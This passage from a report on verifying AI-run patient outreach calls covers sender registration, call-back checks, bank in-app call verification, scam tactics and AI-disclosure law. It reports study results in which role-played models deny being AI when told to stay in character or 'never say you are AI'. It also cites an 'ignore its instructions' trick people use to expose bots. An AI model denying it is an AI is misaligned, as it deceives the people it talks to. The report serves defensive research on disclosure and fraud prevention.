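Messaging suppliers add to the confusion. HotDoc, an Australian company that handles messages for medical practices, registered its own name as the sender for all of them. According to HotDoc's *Stronger SMS scam protection for your patients with Registered Sender ID* (2026), recalls and test results arrive from "HotDoc", with the practice's name in the message, while appointment reminders come from a mobile number so that patients can reply. This saves each practice the registration paperwork, but a patient who has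 never heard of HotDoc gets genuine texts from two senders, neither showing the clinic's name at the top. A scammer's fake reminder from a mobile number would arrive the same way as a real one.

### Choosing a channel for AI outreach

The clinic's choice depends partly on whether the woman needs to reply. In a country with a register, an SMS from a registered name reaches almost any phone. It suits a short notice that her test is overdue and that the clinic will post a kit if she calls. An AI agent that converses by SMS has to use an ordinary number, which no name register protects. RCS offers both a verified name and replies, so it is better for conversations where patients' phones support it. On other phones, the fallback SMS should use the registered name and ask the patient to ring the clinic.

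Messaging apps such as WhatsApp suit people who have already chosen to hear from the clinic. WhatsApp requires businesses to get people's agreement before messaging them, which rules out most first contacts. The sailing club's move worked because its members knew the club and joined the groups themselves.

Email has the most thorough checks of these channels, but it is a poor way to reach many of the people who most need outreach. WellSpan's AI agent phoned its patients because email was unlikely to reach them. Even so, a clinic that never emails patients should set its domain's policy to "reject", because that costs almost nothing and lets email providers refuse messages that forge its address.

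Before the AI agent sends anything, the clinic should list every supplier that will contact patients for it and the name, number or domain each will use. It should register the sender names to itself where the rules allow, and ask each supplier which company delivers its texts, something Casey's club couldn't find out. It can then send test messages to phones on each network and to the main email services, as it does with calls. When it changes supplier, it should remove the old supplier's key and permissions so that company can't keep sending authenticated messages in the clinic's name.

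## Giving the recipient an independent way to check

A criminal who steals the clinic's password can send texts that pass every check on the woman's phone. She can still detect the scam if she ignores the text and asks the clinic herself. This is an independent check, which confirms a contact by a route the recipient already knows, such as the phone number on an old appointment letter. She needs a route she already knows because anything in a text or call, including an offer to prove who is contacting her, comes from the person whose honesty is in doubt.

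Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *BVI*, imagine a bank customer who gets a call from someone who says she is from the bank's fraud team. The caller asks for a few details before the bank freezes the account. A brand name on the phone's screen wouldn't show the customer whether the call is genuine, because the screen "is what an attacker controls most easily". To check, the customer needs something she already had before the call.

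### Hanging up and ringing back

The oldest check on a suspicious call is to hang up and contact the organisation directly, which requires only a phone. CommBank's *Why scammers pretend to be your bank* (2026) advises customers of Australia's biggest bank to do this through the bank's website, its app or the number on the back of their card. The AFP, Australia's federal police, recommends the same routes. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) gives similar advice about calls in a relative's cloned voice. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned about such calls in November.

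For the clinic's call, the check goes like this:

1. The woman ends the call without confirming her name, address or date of birth.
2. She finds the clinic's number on a letter or appointment card, and doesn't use one that the caller, a voicemail or a text gave her.
3. She rings it and asks whether the clinic called her, and why.

Even if the receptionist can't answer that question, the woman can ask for a test kit. She is now talking to the real clinic, so it no longer matters who rang her first. No other proof in this report works when the sender has prepared so little.

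Calling back immediately is risky on some lines. Which?'s *Deepfake phone calls* warns that scammers can keep the line open after the recipient hangs up, and suggests using a different phone or waiting 10 to 15 minutes.

*Spoofing Against Spoofing* describes a way for phones to call back automatically. Before ringing, the recipient's phone holds the incoming call, dials the displayed number and sends a random number. Only someone who controls the displayed line can receive the random number and return it, so a scammer who has spoofed the clinic's number fails the check. The phone then rings and shows the result. But the check starts only if the caller's equipment signals that it supports the system. A scammer can leave out the signal, and until most honest callers use the system, the recipient can conclude very little from a missing result.

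### Apps that show who is calling

Monzo, a British app-based bank, added a feature called Call Status in September 2023. A customer who gets a call from "Monzo" can open the app to see whether a member of staff is on the phone to her at that moment. Burner (2024), in *Battling Impersonation Scams*, explains that Monzo runs its own phone system and app, so it could link the two and update the status in real time. If the customer's phone is offline, the app can't check, and it advises her not to talk to anyone who claims to be from the bank until she is back online.

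Monzo received about 700 reports of suspected fraud a month through the feature, according to Burner. Which?'s *Monzo unveils three fraud-fighting tools* gives a total of more than 4,000 for part of one year. Each report came from someone who checked the app, but the reports don't show how many victims never opened it. They also leave out customers who checked, saw that the call was genuine and stayed on the line, the group an honest sender most wants to count.

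Revolut, another app-based bank, detects when a customer opens its app during a call, including a call made through another app, and shows whether she is talking to its staff. The check appears where the harm would happen, because a scammer who wants a transfer usually has to get the victim into her banking app.

In CommBank's version, CallerCheck, a staff member instead triggers a notification in the customer's app during the call, and the customer logs in to confirm the call. A customer who gets a notification when not on a call can select "No", and the bank then locks their online access as a precaution. CommBank's *What is CallerCheck?* says that it also works for landline calls if the customer has the app. Chvátal's *Volá vám skutečně pracovník Fio banky?* reports that the Czech bank Fio has added a similar check.

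In May 2026 Google announced a system that checks bank calls automatically. When a call seems to come from a participating bank, an Android phone queries that bank's app, and if the app can't confirm the call, the phone ends it. The first banks were Revolut, Itaú and Nubank, according to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026). *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Banco do Brasil as saying that its work with Google has already helped prevent fraudulent calls, though the bank gives no numbers.

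Google describes this as protection against spoofed numbers. If a scammer calls from an ordinary mobile and says he is from Nubank, the check may never start, because the phone doesn't associate his number with the bank. According to Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, the feature doesn't cover every bank or every call, and customers must have installed the app and signed in.

Automatic hanging up also creates a new way for genuine calls to be rejected. Suppose a bank hires an outside company to run an AI agent, and that company displays the bank's number but doesn't report its calls to the bank's systems. The bank's app would find no record of a genuine call, and customers' phones would cut it off. Any sender that joins such a scheme first has to connect its systems to every supplier that calls on its behalf.

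A hospital could build something like Call Status into its patient app. But WellSpan's AI agent phoned people because they had no active online account, so an app would have helped almost none of them.

### One number for every bank

In Britain, anyone who gets an unexpected call about money can hang up, dial 159 and choose their bank from a menu to reach its real staff. The number is easy to remember, so nobody has to look for their bank card while a caller is pressuring them. Martin Lewis, a consumer campaigner, suggests asking the caller which department they work in before hanging up, so that the bank can connect the customer to the right people.

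The 159 service began in September 2021 and took 75,000 calls in its first six months, about 400 a day, according to Mobile UK's *STOP SCAMS UK 159 Short Code Number Generates 75,000 Calls* (2022). Stop Scams UK's *159 passes one million calls* later reported more than 1,600 a day, with 21 participating banking brands covering 99.2% of British current accounts. Some of that fourfold rise must come from the banks that joined in between.

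It is harder to say how much fraud 159 prevents. Actuarial Post's *£1.28bn payment fraud bill shows importance of 159 service* cites 248,070 cases in 2025 in which a victim was tricked into making a payment, with losses of £576.4 million. Phone contact started 17% of the cases and accounted for 28% of the losses, or roughly 42,000 cases and £161 million. If 159 still takes 1,600 calls a day, it receives about 14 calls for each case that started by phone. But the published totals don't separate callers who stopped a scam in time from those who were checking a genuine call or just wanted a short number for their bank.

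Stop Scams UK says a few phone companies haven't connected to 159 yet. Low public awareness may be a bigger problem. MoneyWeek's *159* says few people seem to know about the number, and the insurance specialists quoted by Actuarial Post doubt that most employees would know when to use it.

The woman with the overdue screening can't use 159, because it connects people only to banks. A health service could copy the design, with one short number and a menu of hospitals, so each clinic wouldn't have to teach patients its own number.

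### A code agreed in advance

A sender that has already met the recipient can give her a code and quote it in later contacts. In the Nigerian trial described earlier, people were only slightly more likely to reply to a research lab's text if it included their code, and the difference could have been due to chance.

Byrne and colleagues also randomly assigned participants either to choose their own code or to be given one. The reply rates below come from the paper's regressions.

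| | Text without the code | Text with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Lab assigned the code | 19.8% | 25.5% |
| Participant chose the code | 30.1% | 30.9% |

With an assigned code, the gain was 5.7 points, but the margin of error is about 8 points either way. With a chosen code, there was almost no gain. The clearest difference was among people who got a text without a code. Those who had chosen their own code were 10 points more likely to reply than those who had been assigned one, which is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps choosing a code made the lab easier to remember. If so, a scammer who used the lab's name would have benefited too, because these people remembered the lab and didn't insist on seeing the code.

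The lab's request offered people nothing, so they had little reason to think about whether it was genuine. Being busy or forgetting was the most common reason for not replying, whether or not the text included the code. Every text in the trial was genuine, so the trial couldn't show whether a code helps people reject a fake. Testing that would require sending the harmless imitations described earlier, with the code missing or wrong.

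When asked which kind of code they would prefer, 82% of participants chose a number, 12% a word and 6% a phrase. They had just spent weeks using a numerical code, so their preference may come from habit.

The clinic can give out codes most safely on paper or in person. Byrne and colleagues sent theirs by text as a reminder, which is convenient but lets anyone who can read the phone's messages find the code. Once the AI agent has read a code aloud, anyone who overheard it can use it, so the clinic should print a new one on each invitation letter. The letter should also say what to do if the caller doesn't quote the code.

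### Safe words at home

Families can use the same idea against cloned voices. Arshad quotes Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, recommending that relatives agree on a code word only they know. The person who answers should ask for the word and never say it first, because a scammer could repeat it.

A safe word might not have saved Deborah Del Mastro. The man who rang her played a few seconds of sobbing, cut it off and ordered her not to speak, so she had no chance to question the "daughter". She could still have refused to pay until somebody gave the word, and if nobody could, the man probably didn't have her daughter. But a real daughter might forget the word in a panic, so families need a second check, such as ringing the person's own phone, which is how Del Mastro's ordeal ended.

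Phones can do this without anyone having to remember a word. *CallShield* (2026) describes a system in which two people who trust each other store the same secret key on their phones in advance. During a call, the caller's phone uses the key to calculate a code and sends it over the audio, and the other phone checks it. Unlike a spoken word, the code doesn't reveal the secret. According to nocash.ro, Google's phone app has a related feature for saved contacts. If a call seems to come from a contact but lacks the expected signal, the recipient's phone checks with the contact's phone and warns the recipient if no call is under way. Both people need Android phones with Google's apps.

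### Who should prove themselves first

Many genuine callers begin with a question like "Can I take your date of birth before we go on?" A clinic has a good reason to ask, but it hasn't yet given the patient any evidence that the call is genuine, and every such call gets patients used to giving personal data to strangers.

Scammers can also easily relay secrets that the recipient gives the caller. Krebs on Security (2020) describes a woman who was asked for her security word by a caller claiming to be from Citi. After a long hold, the caller told her it was wrong. She gave another, and after a second long pause the caller accepted it. During those pauses, the fraudsters were on the phone with the real bank, posing as her and trying her answers.

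A one-time passcode has the same weakness, because it can help the bank verify the customer but doesn't help the customer verify the caller. *Customer justified in disclosing code to what she believed was bank employee* (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, 2024) describes a New Zealand bank that refused to refund a customer because she had shared such a code with a scammer, against the bank's terms. The ombudsman found that she had been justified in sharing it. Forbidding customers to share codes doesn't help much if they can't tell who is asking.

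In mutual authentication, each side proves its identity to the other. The sender should go first, since it started the contact. The clinic's call could run like this:

1. The AI agent says that it is an automated assistant calling for Riverside Clinic with a message for the woman. It asks her not to give any personal details yet, and doesn't mention her health.
2. It offers her a choice. She can open the clinic's app now, or hang up and ring the number on any of its letters. It tells her that the offer will still be there tomorrow.
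3. If she opens the app, she sees a message that the clinic is calling her, with the time the call began. A caller without access to the clinic's systems can't put that message there.
4. She taps to confirm. Her login has already identified her, so the agent can tell her about the overdue test without asking for her date of birth.
5. If she rings back instead, the receptionist can ask for it, because the woman chose the number.

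The British government's cyber security agency, the NCSC, gives the same advice about calls that involve personal information. Its *Business communications* recommends letting the customer make contact because this "significantly inhibits fraudsters". It also tells organisations not to ask for personal details in their messages and to give people a way to check those messages independently.

CallerCheck comes close to this exchange, but scammers can exploit its fallback. CommBank tells customers to ask the caller to use CallerCheck, but uses its standard identification questions when a customer doesn't have a recent version of the app. A scammer can therefore claim that the customer's app is out of date and start asking the questions. Monzo avoids this problem by telling customers to hang up on any caller who offers a reason why the status isn't working. It also never phones without first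 arranging the call in the app's chat. A clinic could adopt the same rule and tell patients to hang up and ring the number on their letters if the check fails for any reason.

Pothapala and colleagues propose a version that phones could run by themselves. The recipient's phone sends the caller's system a random number. The system signs the number, the time and the line the call came in on with the organisation's private key. The phone then looks up the organisation in a public record to check that the signature is genuine, the credential is still valid and the organisation may use that line. A recording of an earlier proof fails because the random number has changed. The design passed all 27 of the researchers' automated tests, but these ran on a simulated ledger, with no real calls or recipients.

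In this design, if a credential has merely expired, the phone withholds the "verified" mark but doesn't label the call as fraud. If the phone can't check whether a credential is still valid, it shows the status as unknown. A clinic's app also needs a result between "verified" and "fraud", or a dropped internet connection will make a genuine call look like a scam.

### How scammers get round the check

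A scammer's simplest attack is to supply the means of checking, such as a text that gives his own number to "confirm this message". A web search can also lead back to him, because he can buy an advert or post a page with a false customer service number, and a worried person may take the first result. A number the recipient already has on paper or in her contacts avoids both problems.

Some scammers persuade the victim to dial a forwarding code, which sends her incoming calls to their phone. She can still call the clinic, but the scammer answers when the clinic calls her, so any check that relies on the organisation calling back fails. Pogorelec reports that from early December 2026 Android phones, starting with Google's Pixel and some others, will show a warning before a forwarding code takes effect and stop apps from switching on forwarding in the background. The clinic's own number needs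 protection as well, because anyone who gets it moved to another phone company will receive calls from patients who are checking. The NCSC tells organisations to ask their provider to block such transfers.

Scammers who work in pairs are harder to stop. One calls the bank and pretends to be the victim, while the other calls the victim and pretends to be the bank. According to a police warning in Broker Daily, they use what they learn on each call to pass security checks on the other and to create credible-looking "proof". If the victim then asks her bank whether it is on the phone with her, the bank could sincerely say yes, because it believes the first scammer is her.

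The answer should therefore include who called whom. CallerCheck uses different buttons for the two cases. A customer the bank has called selects "Yes, I want to continue", while a customer who has called the bank selects "Yes, I did". If a customer received a call ten minutes ago and is now asked about a call she supposedly made, she has a clue that someone else is using her name. The clue is small, though, and the scammer will be telling her which button to press.

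A scammer can also trigger a genuine message. CommBank's *Stay aware of the latest scams and alerts* describes a scam from May 2026 in which the caller offers to book the customer a branch appointment and does so on the bank's real website. A confirmation text arrives while they are talking, making the caller look honest. Anyone with the woman's phone number might do the same through a clinic's online booking form. The clinic can reduce the risk by adding to its confirmations: "Someone booked this on our website. This message doesn't show that a caller is from the clinic."

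### What checking costs

Every check takes effort, mostly from the recipient. Ringing back means finding a letter, getting through a menu and perhaps waiting on hold, all for a test she didn't ask for. Some of the Nigerian participants were busy or forgot, even though they only had to reply to a text. Some patients who hang up to check will never ring back, so the clinic will lose them by being careful. It should accept that loss, because an agent that discourages people from hanging up is behaving like a scammer.

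Answering patients who ring back to check takes staff time. Suppose the AI agent speaks to 500 patients a day and one in five rings back for four minutes. That makes 100 calls and nearly seven hours of work, about one full-time receptionist. Some of that time is useful anyway, because patients can order the kit on the same call. But AI outreach looks cheap partly because nobody has budgeted for the replies, and a clinic that can't staff the line should call fewer people each day.

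In-app checks are quicker, but they leave out anyone without a smartphone, a data connection or the confidence to switch apps during a call. For these patients, the clinic could set up an automated line on its published number. A patient would ring from the phone that received the call and hear whether the clinic had called that number today. Because someone else could spoof her number, the line should give no name and no reason for the call. It would work from a landline and in the evening, with no queue.

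### A line whose staff can see the AI's calls

The check fails if the woman rings the right number and the receptionist has never heard of any AI agent. The receptionist will naturally say, "We don't make calls like that," which will seem to confirm that a genuine offer is a scam. The woman may then warn her friends.

Staff who answer the published number need a live record of every outreach call and text. It should show the time, the number called, the number displayed, the purpose, what the agent was allowed to ask for, and whether the clinic or the patient started the contact. A record updated nightly would be out of date, because most people who check will do so within minutes. If an outside company makes the calls, its contract should require it to log each call before dialling.

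The receptionist should check that the caller is the patient before confirming anything, or a relative could learn about the screening by calling. Then she can say yes, no or "I can't tell yet". If she can't tell yet, she should note the question, find out the answer and send it by letter or through the patient's account.

The agent can shorten the check by giving the woman a reference number before she hangs up. A number invented by a scammer won't match anything on the receptionist's screen. The agent should never supply the phone number to ring. It can say "the number on your appointment letter", and the clinic should print the same number on all its letters. If the clinic puts that number on the Do Not Originate list described earlier, it can add a rule that patients may find easier to remember: "You can ring us on this number, but we will never ring you from it."

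Each "no" is also worth recording, because if five patients in a morning ask about calls the clinic didn't make, somebody is probably using its name. Staff can then put a warning on the website and tell the phone companies that afternoon.

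## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

When the woman rings her clinic to check, the receptionist can confirm that the clinic called her, but the woman may still not know that she was talking to an AI. An honest sender can tell her, and European Union law now requires it. But a scammer can say the same thing or leave it out, and some people hang up as soon as they hear it. The clinic may therefore lose patients by saying something that does not prove its honesty.

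### What the law requires of an unsolicited call

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the act this summer, gave the makers of existing generative systems until 2 December to start marking their output. It gave AI callers no extra time, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

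The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops or commissions the AI system and sells it or uses it under its own name. A hospital that buys a ready-made agent therefore depends on its supplier to build in the notice, but a hospital that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name is itself the provider. Suppliers outside the EU have the same duty when they offer their agents there.

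The article covers AI systems that hold a two-way exchange with a person, even if the AI starts it. It probably doesn't cover texts that patients can't answer or simple phone menus. It also doesn't cover an AI-drafted email if a member of staff properly reviews and sends it, but it does if staff only had the chance to step in.

For phone calls, the Commission expects a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone is not enough, nor is the word "assistant" by itself, which could describe a person. An agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. It must say truthfully what it is if the recipient asks, and say so unprompted if she seems confused. One notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders will probably be needed with older people and in conversations about health or money.

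The article exempts cases in which the AI is obvious, but the Commission's guidelines limit this to situations with "almost no doubt left", so the exemption doesn't cover an AI with a natural voice that calls the general public. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Fines can reach the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for a small firm.

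American law mainly concerns consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, as the FCC (2024) summarises it, bans calls to homes that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed beforehand or an exception applies. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so an AI agent needs the same consent as a recorded robocall. A patient who has given her clinic her number may count as having agreed to calls about her care.

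Someone who has consented to a call may still not know that an AI is speaking. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed requiring callers to tell people when a call is AI-generated and to mention AI when asking for consent. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the rule. In October 2025 it instead proposed loosening several robocall rules, including the one on giving a phone number in prerecorded calls, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

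The Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to waive the consent rule so that political organisations could ring mobile phones with artificial voices before November's midterm elections. It argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that campaigns would use the calls to deceive voters. When the comment period closed on 19 October, a spokesperson said the FCC had no plans to issue an order (EconoTimes, 2026, *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes*).

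California's 2018 bot law bans using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A bot's owner can avoid liability by disclosing that it is a bot. Researchers sometimes describe the law as a much broader duty on AI systems to identify themselves, as *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) does. A clinic's phone call about a free test kit falls outside the law because the call isn't online and the clinic isn't selling anything or seeking a vote.

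| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | US robocall law | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to AI since | August 2026 | February 2024 (FCC ruling) | July 2019 |
| Must the clinic's AI say on the phone that it is an AI? | Yes, at the start | The FCC proposed this in 2024 but does not appear to have adopted it | No, because the law covers bots online |
| Does the clinic need consent before calling? | Article 50 doesn't deal with this | Yes, with exceptions | No |
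| Who carries the duty? | The provider of the AI system | The caller | Whoever uses the bot |

### What disclosure costs the caller

The best-known estimate is from 2019, when Xueming Luo and colleagues ran an experiment on outbound sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as skilled human sellers. When the bot disclosed that it was a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79%. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as the first large experiment of its kind. If a screening campaign saw the same drop, 100 accepted kits would become about 20.

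There are good reasons to doubt that it would. The 2019 bots were selling a financial product, and few customers had talked to a capable AI by then. But there are not many recent experiments that could replace the figure. Chen and colleagues studied an AI seller at a Chinese matchmaking service and found that 72% of its conversations reached the closing stage of a sale, yet none reached the researchers' threshold for customer trust. The study didn't test disclosure, so it shows only that an AI seller can have other problems.

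The most useful recent evidence is a pair of phone surveys. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) had an AI interviewer call 104 members of an American survey panel in March 2025 and again in April. Nobody told the panel members in advance that an AI would call, but the introduction to each call disclosed it and offered them the chance to hang up.

In April, 70 people picked up. Of these, 29 (41%) hung up during the introduction, 11 left partway through the survey and 30 finished. Some of the 29 would have hung up on any survey, and because no group heard the same voice without the disclosure, we can't tell how many objected to the AI.

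The result still sets an upper limit on how much disclosure reduced completions. If everyone who picked up would have finished had the AI not been disclosed, disclosure cut completions from 70 to 30, or by 57%. The true loss must be smaller, because no phone survey keeps everybody. Allowing for the small sample raises the limit only to about 69%, so an effect as large as the one in 2019 is unlikely here. These people had joined the panel, had answered its surveys before and were paid, so an unfamiliar caller offering a test kit may fare worse.

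Call quality probably affected hang-ups too. In the March survey, only 42% of the people who answered got past the introduction, compared with 59% in April, after the developers had fixed stuttering, delays and awkward silences. The questions and the days of the week also changed, so the repairs may not explain the whole gain. Still, a clinic that blames its hang-ups on the word "AI" should first listen to its calls for similar faults.

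Telling people they are dealing with an AI may even help when the subject is embarrassing. Leybzon and colleagues cite older research suggesting that people answer sensitive questions more honestly when there is no human interviewer. Bowel screening is one such subject, but the woman can only feel less embarrassed with a machine if she knows she is talking to one.

No published experiment seems to compare health calls from AI agents that disclose they are AI with calls from agents that don't. The WellSpan study compared Spanish speakers with English speakers, and Penn Medicine's trial used a phone menu that nobody would mistake for a person. European clinics can no longer run this experiment, because withholding disclosure from one group would violate Article 50.

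They can compare ways of disclosing, though. Detecting a fall in hang-ups from 41% to 31% takes about 360 answered calls for each version, by the formula used earlier for the trial. In *FEND* (Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva, 2026), a live person answered 48.1% of 1,000 outbound calls by AI agents. At that rate, the clinic would need to call about 750 people per version, which a large clinic could do in a few days.

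### Whether an AI admits it when asked

A recipient who isn't told whether they are dealing with an AI can ask. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, examined how people ask this question and how models answer it.

The researchers first surveyed 503 people in Britain. Of these, 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers then wrote scenarios based on such reports and on Reddit threads about scams and dating, and asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. They collected 3,152 typed or spoken replies in five languages.

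| What people did | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 30.9% | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" |
| Asked about the speaker's life or role | 18.0% | "Are you married?" |
| Asked for something an AI might not manage | 10.7% | "Can we video call?" |
| Tried a known trick for exposing AI | 3.2% | Telling it to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe |
| Didn't ask | 37.3% | Ending the conversation, or checking the story instead |

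Some people in the last group had misread the task. Others checked the caller's story or left the conversation, which would protect the woman better than any question about AI. Participants were least likely to ask directly about AI in the scam and deception scenarios, so a duty to answer direct questions helps least in the calls where people most need it. The participants had also been told to find out whether they were dealing with an AI, but someone who gets a real call may never wonder.

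The models received only the direct questions. Each played a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosing that it was an AI. The share of answers that clearly admitted to being an AI ranged from 8% to 92% across 17 text models, and from 10% to 57% across six speech models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate in text. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 86%, but its older GPT-4o reached 13%.

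Not all the other answers in these figures were lies, because the researchers counted evasive replies as failures along with outright claims to be human. Newer models have also replaced several of those tested, but answers will probably still vary within a single model. The wording of the question explained more of the difference in results than the choice of model did, especially in speech. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted to being an AI less than half the time for some phrasings. A supplier that asks "Are you a robot?" a few times and gets truthful answers has therefore learned little about what its agent will tell patients.

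The researchers then took the best three models of each kind and varied their instructions. Without a role, the models admitted to being an AI in 75–91% of cases. Giving them a role cut this to 52–78%, and telling them to stay in character cut it further. The instruction "Never say you are AI" brought it down to 3–27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% to below 5%.

An answer of "No, I'm a person" is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that a caller is an AI or a human. She asks, and the caller doesn't admit to being an AI. If it were the most forthcoming speech model in the study, which admits it 57% of the time, the chance that she is talking to an AI would fall from 50% only to 30%:

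0.5 × 0.43 ÷ (0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.30

Suppose a woman gets a call that claims to be from a clinic, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the caller is an AI. If a scammer has told the model to deny it, and it admits the truth only 3% of the time, the chance is still 49% after the caller says "no". She learns much more from a "yes", since a human caller has little reason to claim to be a machine, but she still doesn't know whether the clinic sent it.

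### Building the answer into the model

Gausen and colleagues, from the same institute, propose that developers build disclosure into the model itself, an approach they call disclosure by design. Whenever someone directly asks whether it is an AI, the model should clearly say that it is, whatever role it is playing and whatever the company using it has instructed.

The proposal separates identity from role. An AI can truthfully say that it is a maths tutor, because that describes what it is doing, but not that it is human. This lets people use AI companions and role-playing games without constant reminders, while leaving them a reliable way to check whether they are dealing with an AI.

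Labels on a website don't carry over to a phone call, and a company can leave them off when it builds the AI into its own product. Watermarks in AI speech are hard to check during a call. A truthful answer when someone asks whether they are dealing with an AI works on any channel and needs no equipment.

Gausen and colleagues suggest several ways to train a model to admit it is an AI. Developers can reward honest answers about identity during training, have the model criticise its own replies against a written rule, or train it on attempts to make it lie. They can also add a filter that detects the question and blocks a false answer. Instructing a model to disclose isn't enough, because in the researchers' tests, models told to always disclose when asked did so less than 25% of the time when the rest of their instructions told them to hide it.

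They considered a simpler alternative, a fixed phrase such as "AI alert" that would make any AI identify itself. It would be easier to teach and test, but they rejected it because people who had never heard the phrase would get no protection, speakers of other languages would get less, and anyone tampering with a model would know which phrase to disable.

Scammers could avoid this safeguard by using something else. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it without the developer's filters. A phone scam doesn't need the best model available, and it may not need AI at all. Gausen and colleagues accept that their proposal isn't a complete defence and can't help people who never ask whether they are talking to an AI, such as the parents who receive fake kidnapping calls. They reply that a scammer would have to risk the AI answering truthfully or spend effort on preventing it.

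At present, a criminal needs only one sentence of instructions to stop an AI from disclosing that it is an AI. If developers made disclosure harder to switch off, the extra work might put off careless criminals but not organised ones. That modest gain wouldn't justify much investment on its own.

The case for the proposal is stronger for honest senders. In the institute's tests, giving a model a customer service job made it less likely to admit it was an AI, although nobody had asked it to hide this. A clinic could easily cause the same problem by accident. It might name its agent, describe it as a warm receptionist and tell it to stay on topic, then learn from a complaint that the agent had told a patient it was human. Disclosure by design would prevent such mistakes at every clinic that used the model, including those that had never thought about the problem.

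### Honest callers pay and scammers don't have to

By Spence's rule, disclosure doesn't prove honesty, because a scammer can say "I'm an AI assistant" as easily as the clinic can. Regulators can fine the clinic for not disclosing, but they have to find a scammer before they can fine him. If disclosure makes people hang up, it also puts the clinic at a disadvantage to scammers who don't disclose.

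A human scammer might also falsely claim to be an AI. One participant in the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues took a synthetic voice as a sign that the bank was really calling. As more companies use AI agents, a polite announcement that the caller is an AI may come to sound official, and a criminal could play one before taking over as the "specialist".

Suppose again that 100 callers claim to be the woman's clinic and 10 are genuine, and that all 10 are AI agents that say they are AI. If only 9 of the 90 fake callers say the same, a caller who says it has a 53% chance of being genuine (10 in 19). But scammers can easily copy the announcement. If 45 of them did, the chance would fall to 18%, and if all 90 did, it would be 10%, the same as for any caller. A clinic that told patients "our AI always identifies itself, so you can trust it" would encourage scammers to copy the announcement.

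Silence tells her little either. Human staff have nothing to disclose, and she probably can't hear whether a silent caller is synthetic.

So the case for disclosure has to rest on something other than catching scammers. For calls in the EU, the legal requirement is reason enough. Elsewhere, the strongest reason is that a clinic hiding its use of AI would risk its reputation for a few more answered calls. Some patients will find out by asking, by catching the agent in a mistake, or by ringing back to check with the receptionist. A patient who discovers that the caller was a machine pretending to be a nurse has good reason to doubt the next call, even if it comes from a real nurse.

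Disclosure also lets the recipient adjust. The Commission's stated purpose is to help people judge how far to rely on an AI system's output. Someone who knows she is talking to an AI can repeat her address slowly in case it misheard, ask for a member of staff, or decline to discuss her bowels with it. Those decisions are hers, and a clinic shouldn't make them for her, even if it thinks she would refuse if she knew.

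If a patient hangs up because she learns that the caller is an AI, she may miss a cancer that the test would have found, and the scammers are no worse off. An American clinic could defend silence on those grounds. But the size of that loss is unknown, and the clinic can't undo a lie after a patient has discovered it. It can reduce the loss without deceiving anyone by improving the voice, letting patients choose a human caller, or writing to them first so that they expect the AI's call.

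People who dislike talking to an AI will also hang up on a scammer who copies the notice. An honest notice is therefore safer to adopt than tactics like the warm wording and deadline in the earlier example, which helped both the clinic and the scammer.

### When and how to say it

In the 2019 sales experiment, the penalty for disclosure was smaller when the bot identified itself late in the call. The EU no longer allows this, because the notice must come at the first interaction at the latest. Late disclosure was never a good option for a clinic anyway, because the woman would already have confirmed her name and talked about her health while the clinic chose to let her think she was talking to a person.

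The notice should name the clinic and disclose the AI in one short sentence: "Hello, this is Riverside Clinic's AI assistant." The clinic's name comes first so that a patient who hangs up at the word "AI" will at least know which number to look up. No one has tested whether this order keeps more people on the line, but a clinic could do so with the comparison described above. The notice should say "AI" because "automated assistant" might mean a recorded menu. A human name like Ana, spoken in a human-sounding voice, will mislead people unless the notice comes with it.

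The agent should give notice that it is an AI at the start of every call, before it knows who or what has answered. In the sample that Kumar and colleagues examined, voicemail took 44.6% of the calls and an AI assistant on the recipient's phone answered another 6.9%. Their software for telling live people from machines was 94.3% accurate after five seconds of recorded test calls and 98.2% accurate after 15 seconds. On real calls, it still mistook 2.9% of live people for machines. If the agent gives the notice first, people hear it even when the software makes this mistake. A voicemail should include the notice too, and a phone's assistant can pass it on when it asks the recipient whether to take the call.

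That last case may create a new problem. Phone companies and handset makers could let customers reject every caller that announces itself as an AI, and that setting would block only honest agents. Handset makers could avoid this by filtering by the caller's identity instead, which depends on authentication and on the agent credentials described later in this report.

The agent has to tell each person it speaks to that it is an AI, because the Commission counts each person's first interaction separately. If the woman's husband answers and hands her the phone, the agent has to repeat the notice to her. It should also repeat the notice after a long interruption. When the agent passes her to a nurse, the nurse should say that she is human, since her voice won't prove it.

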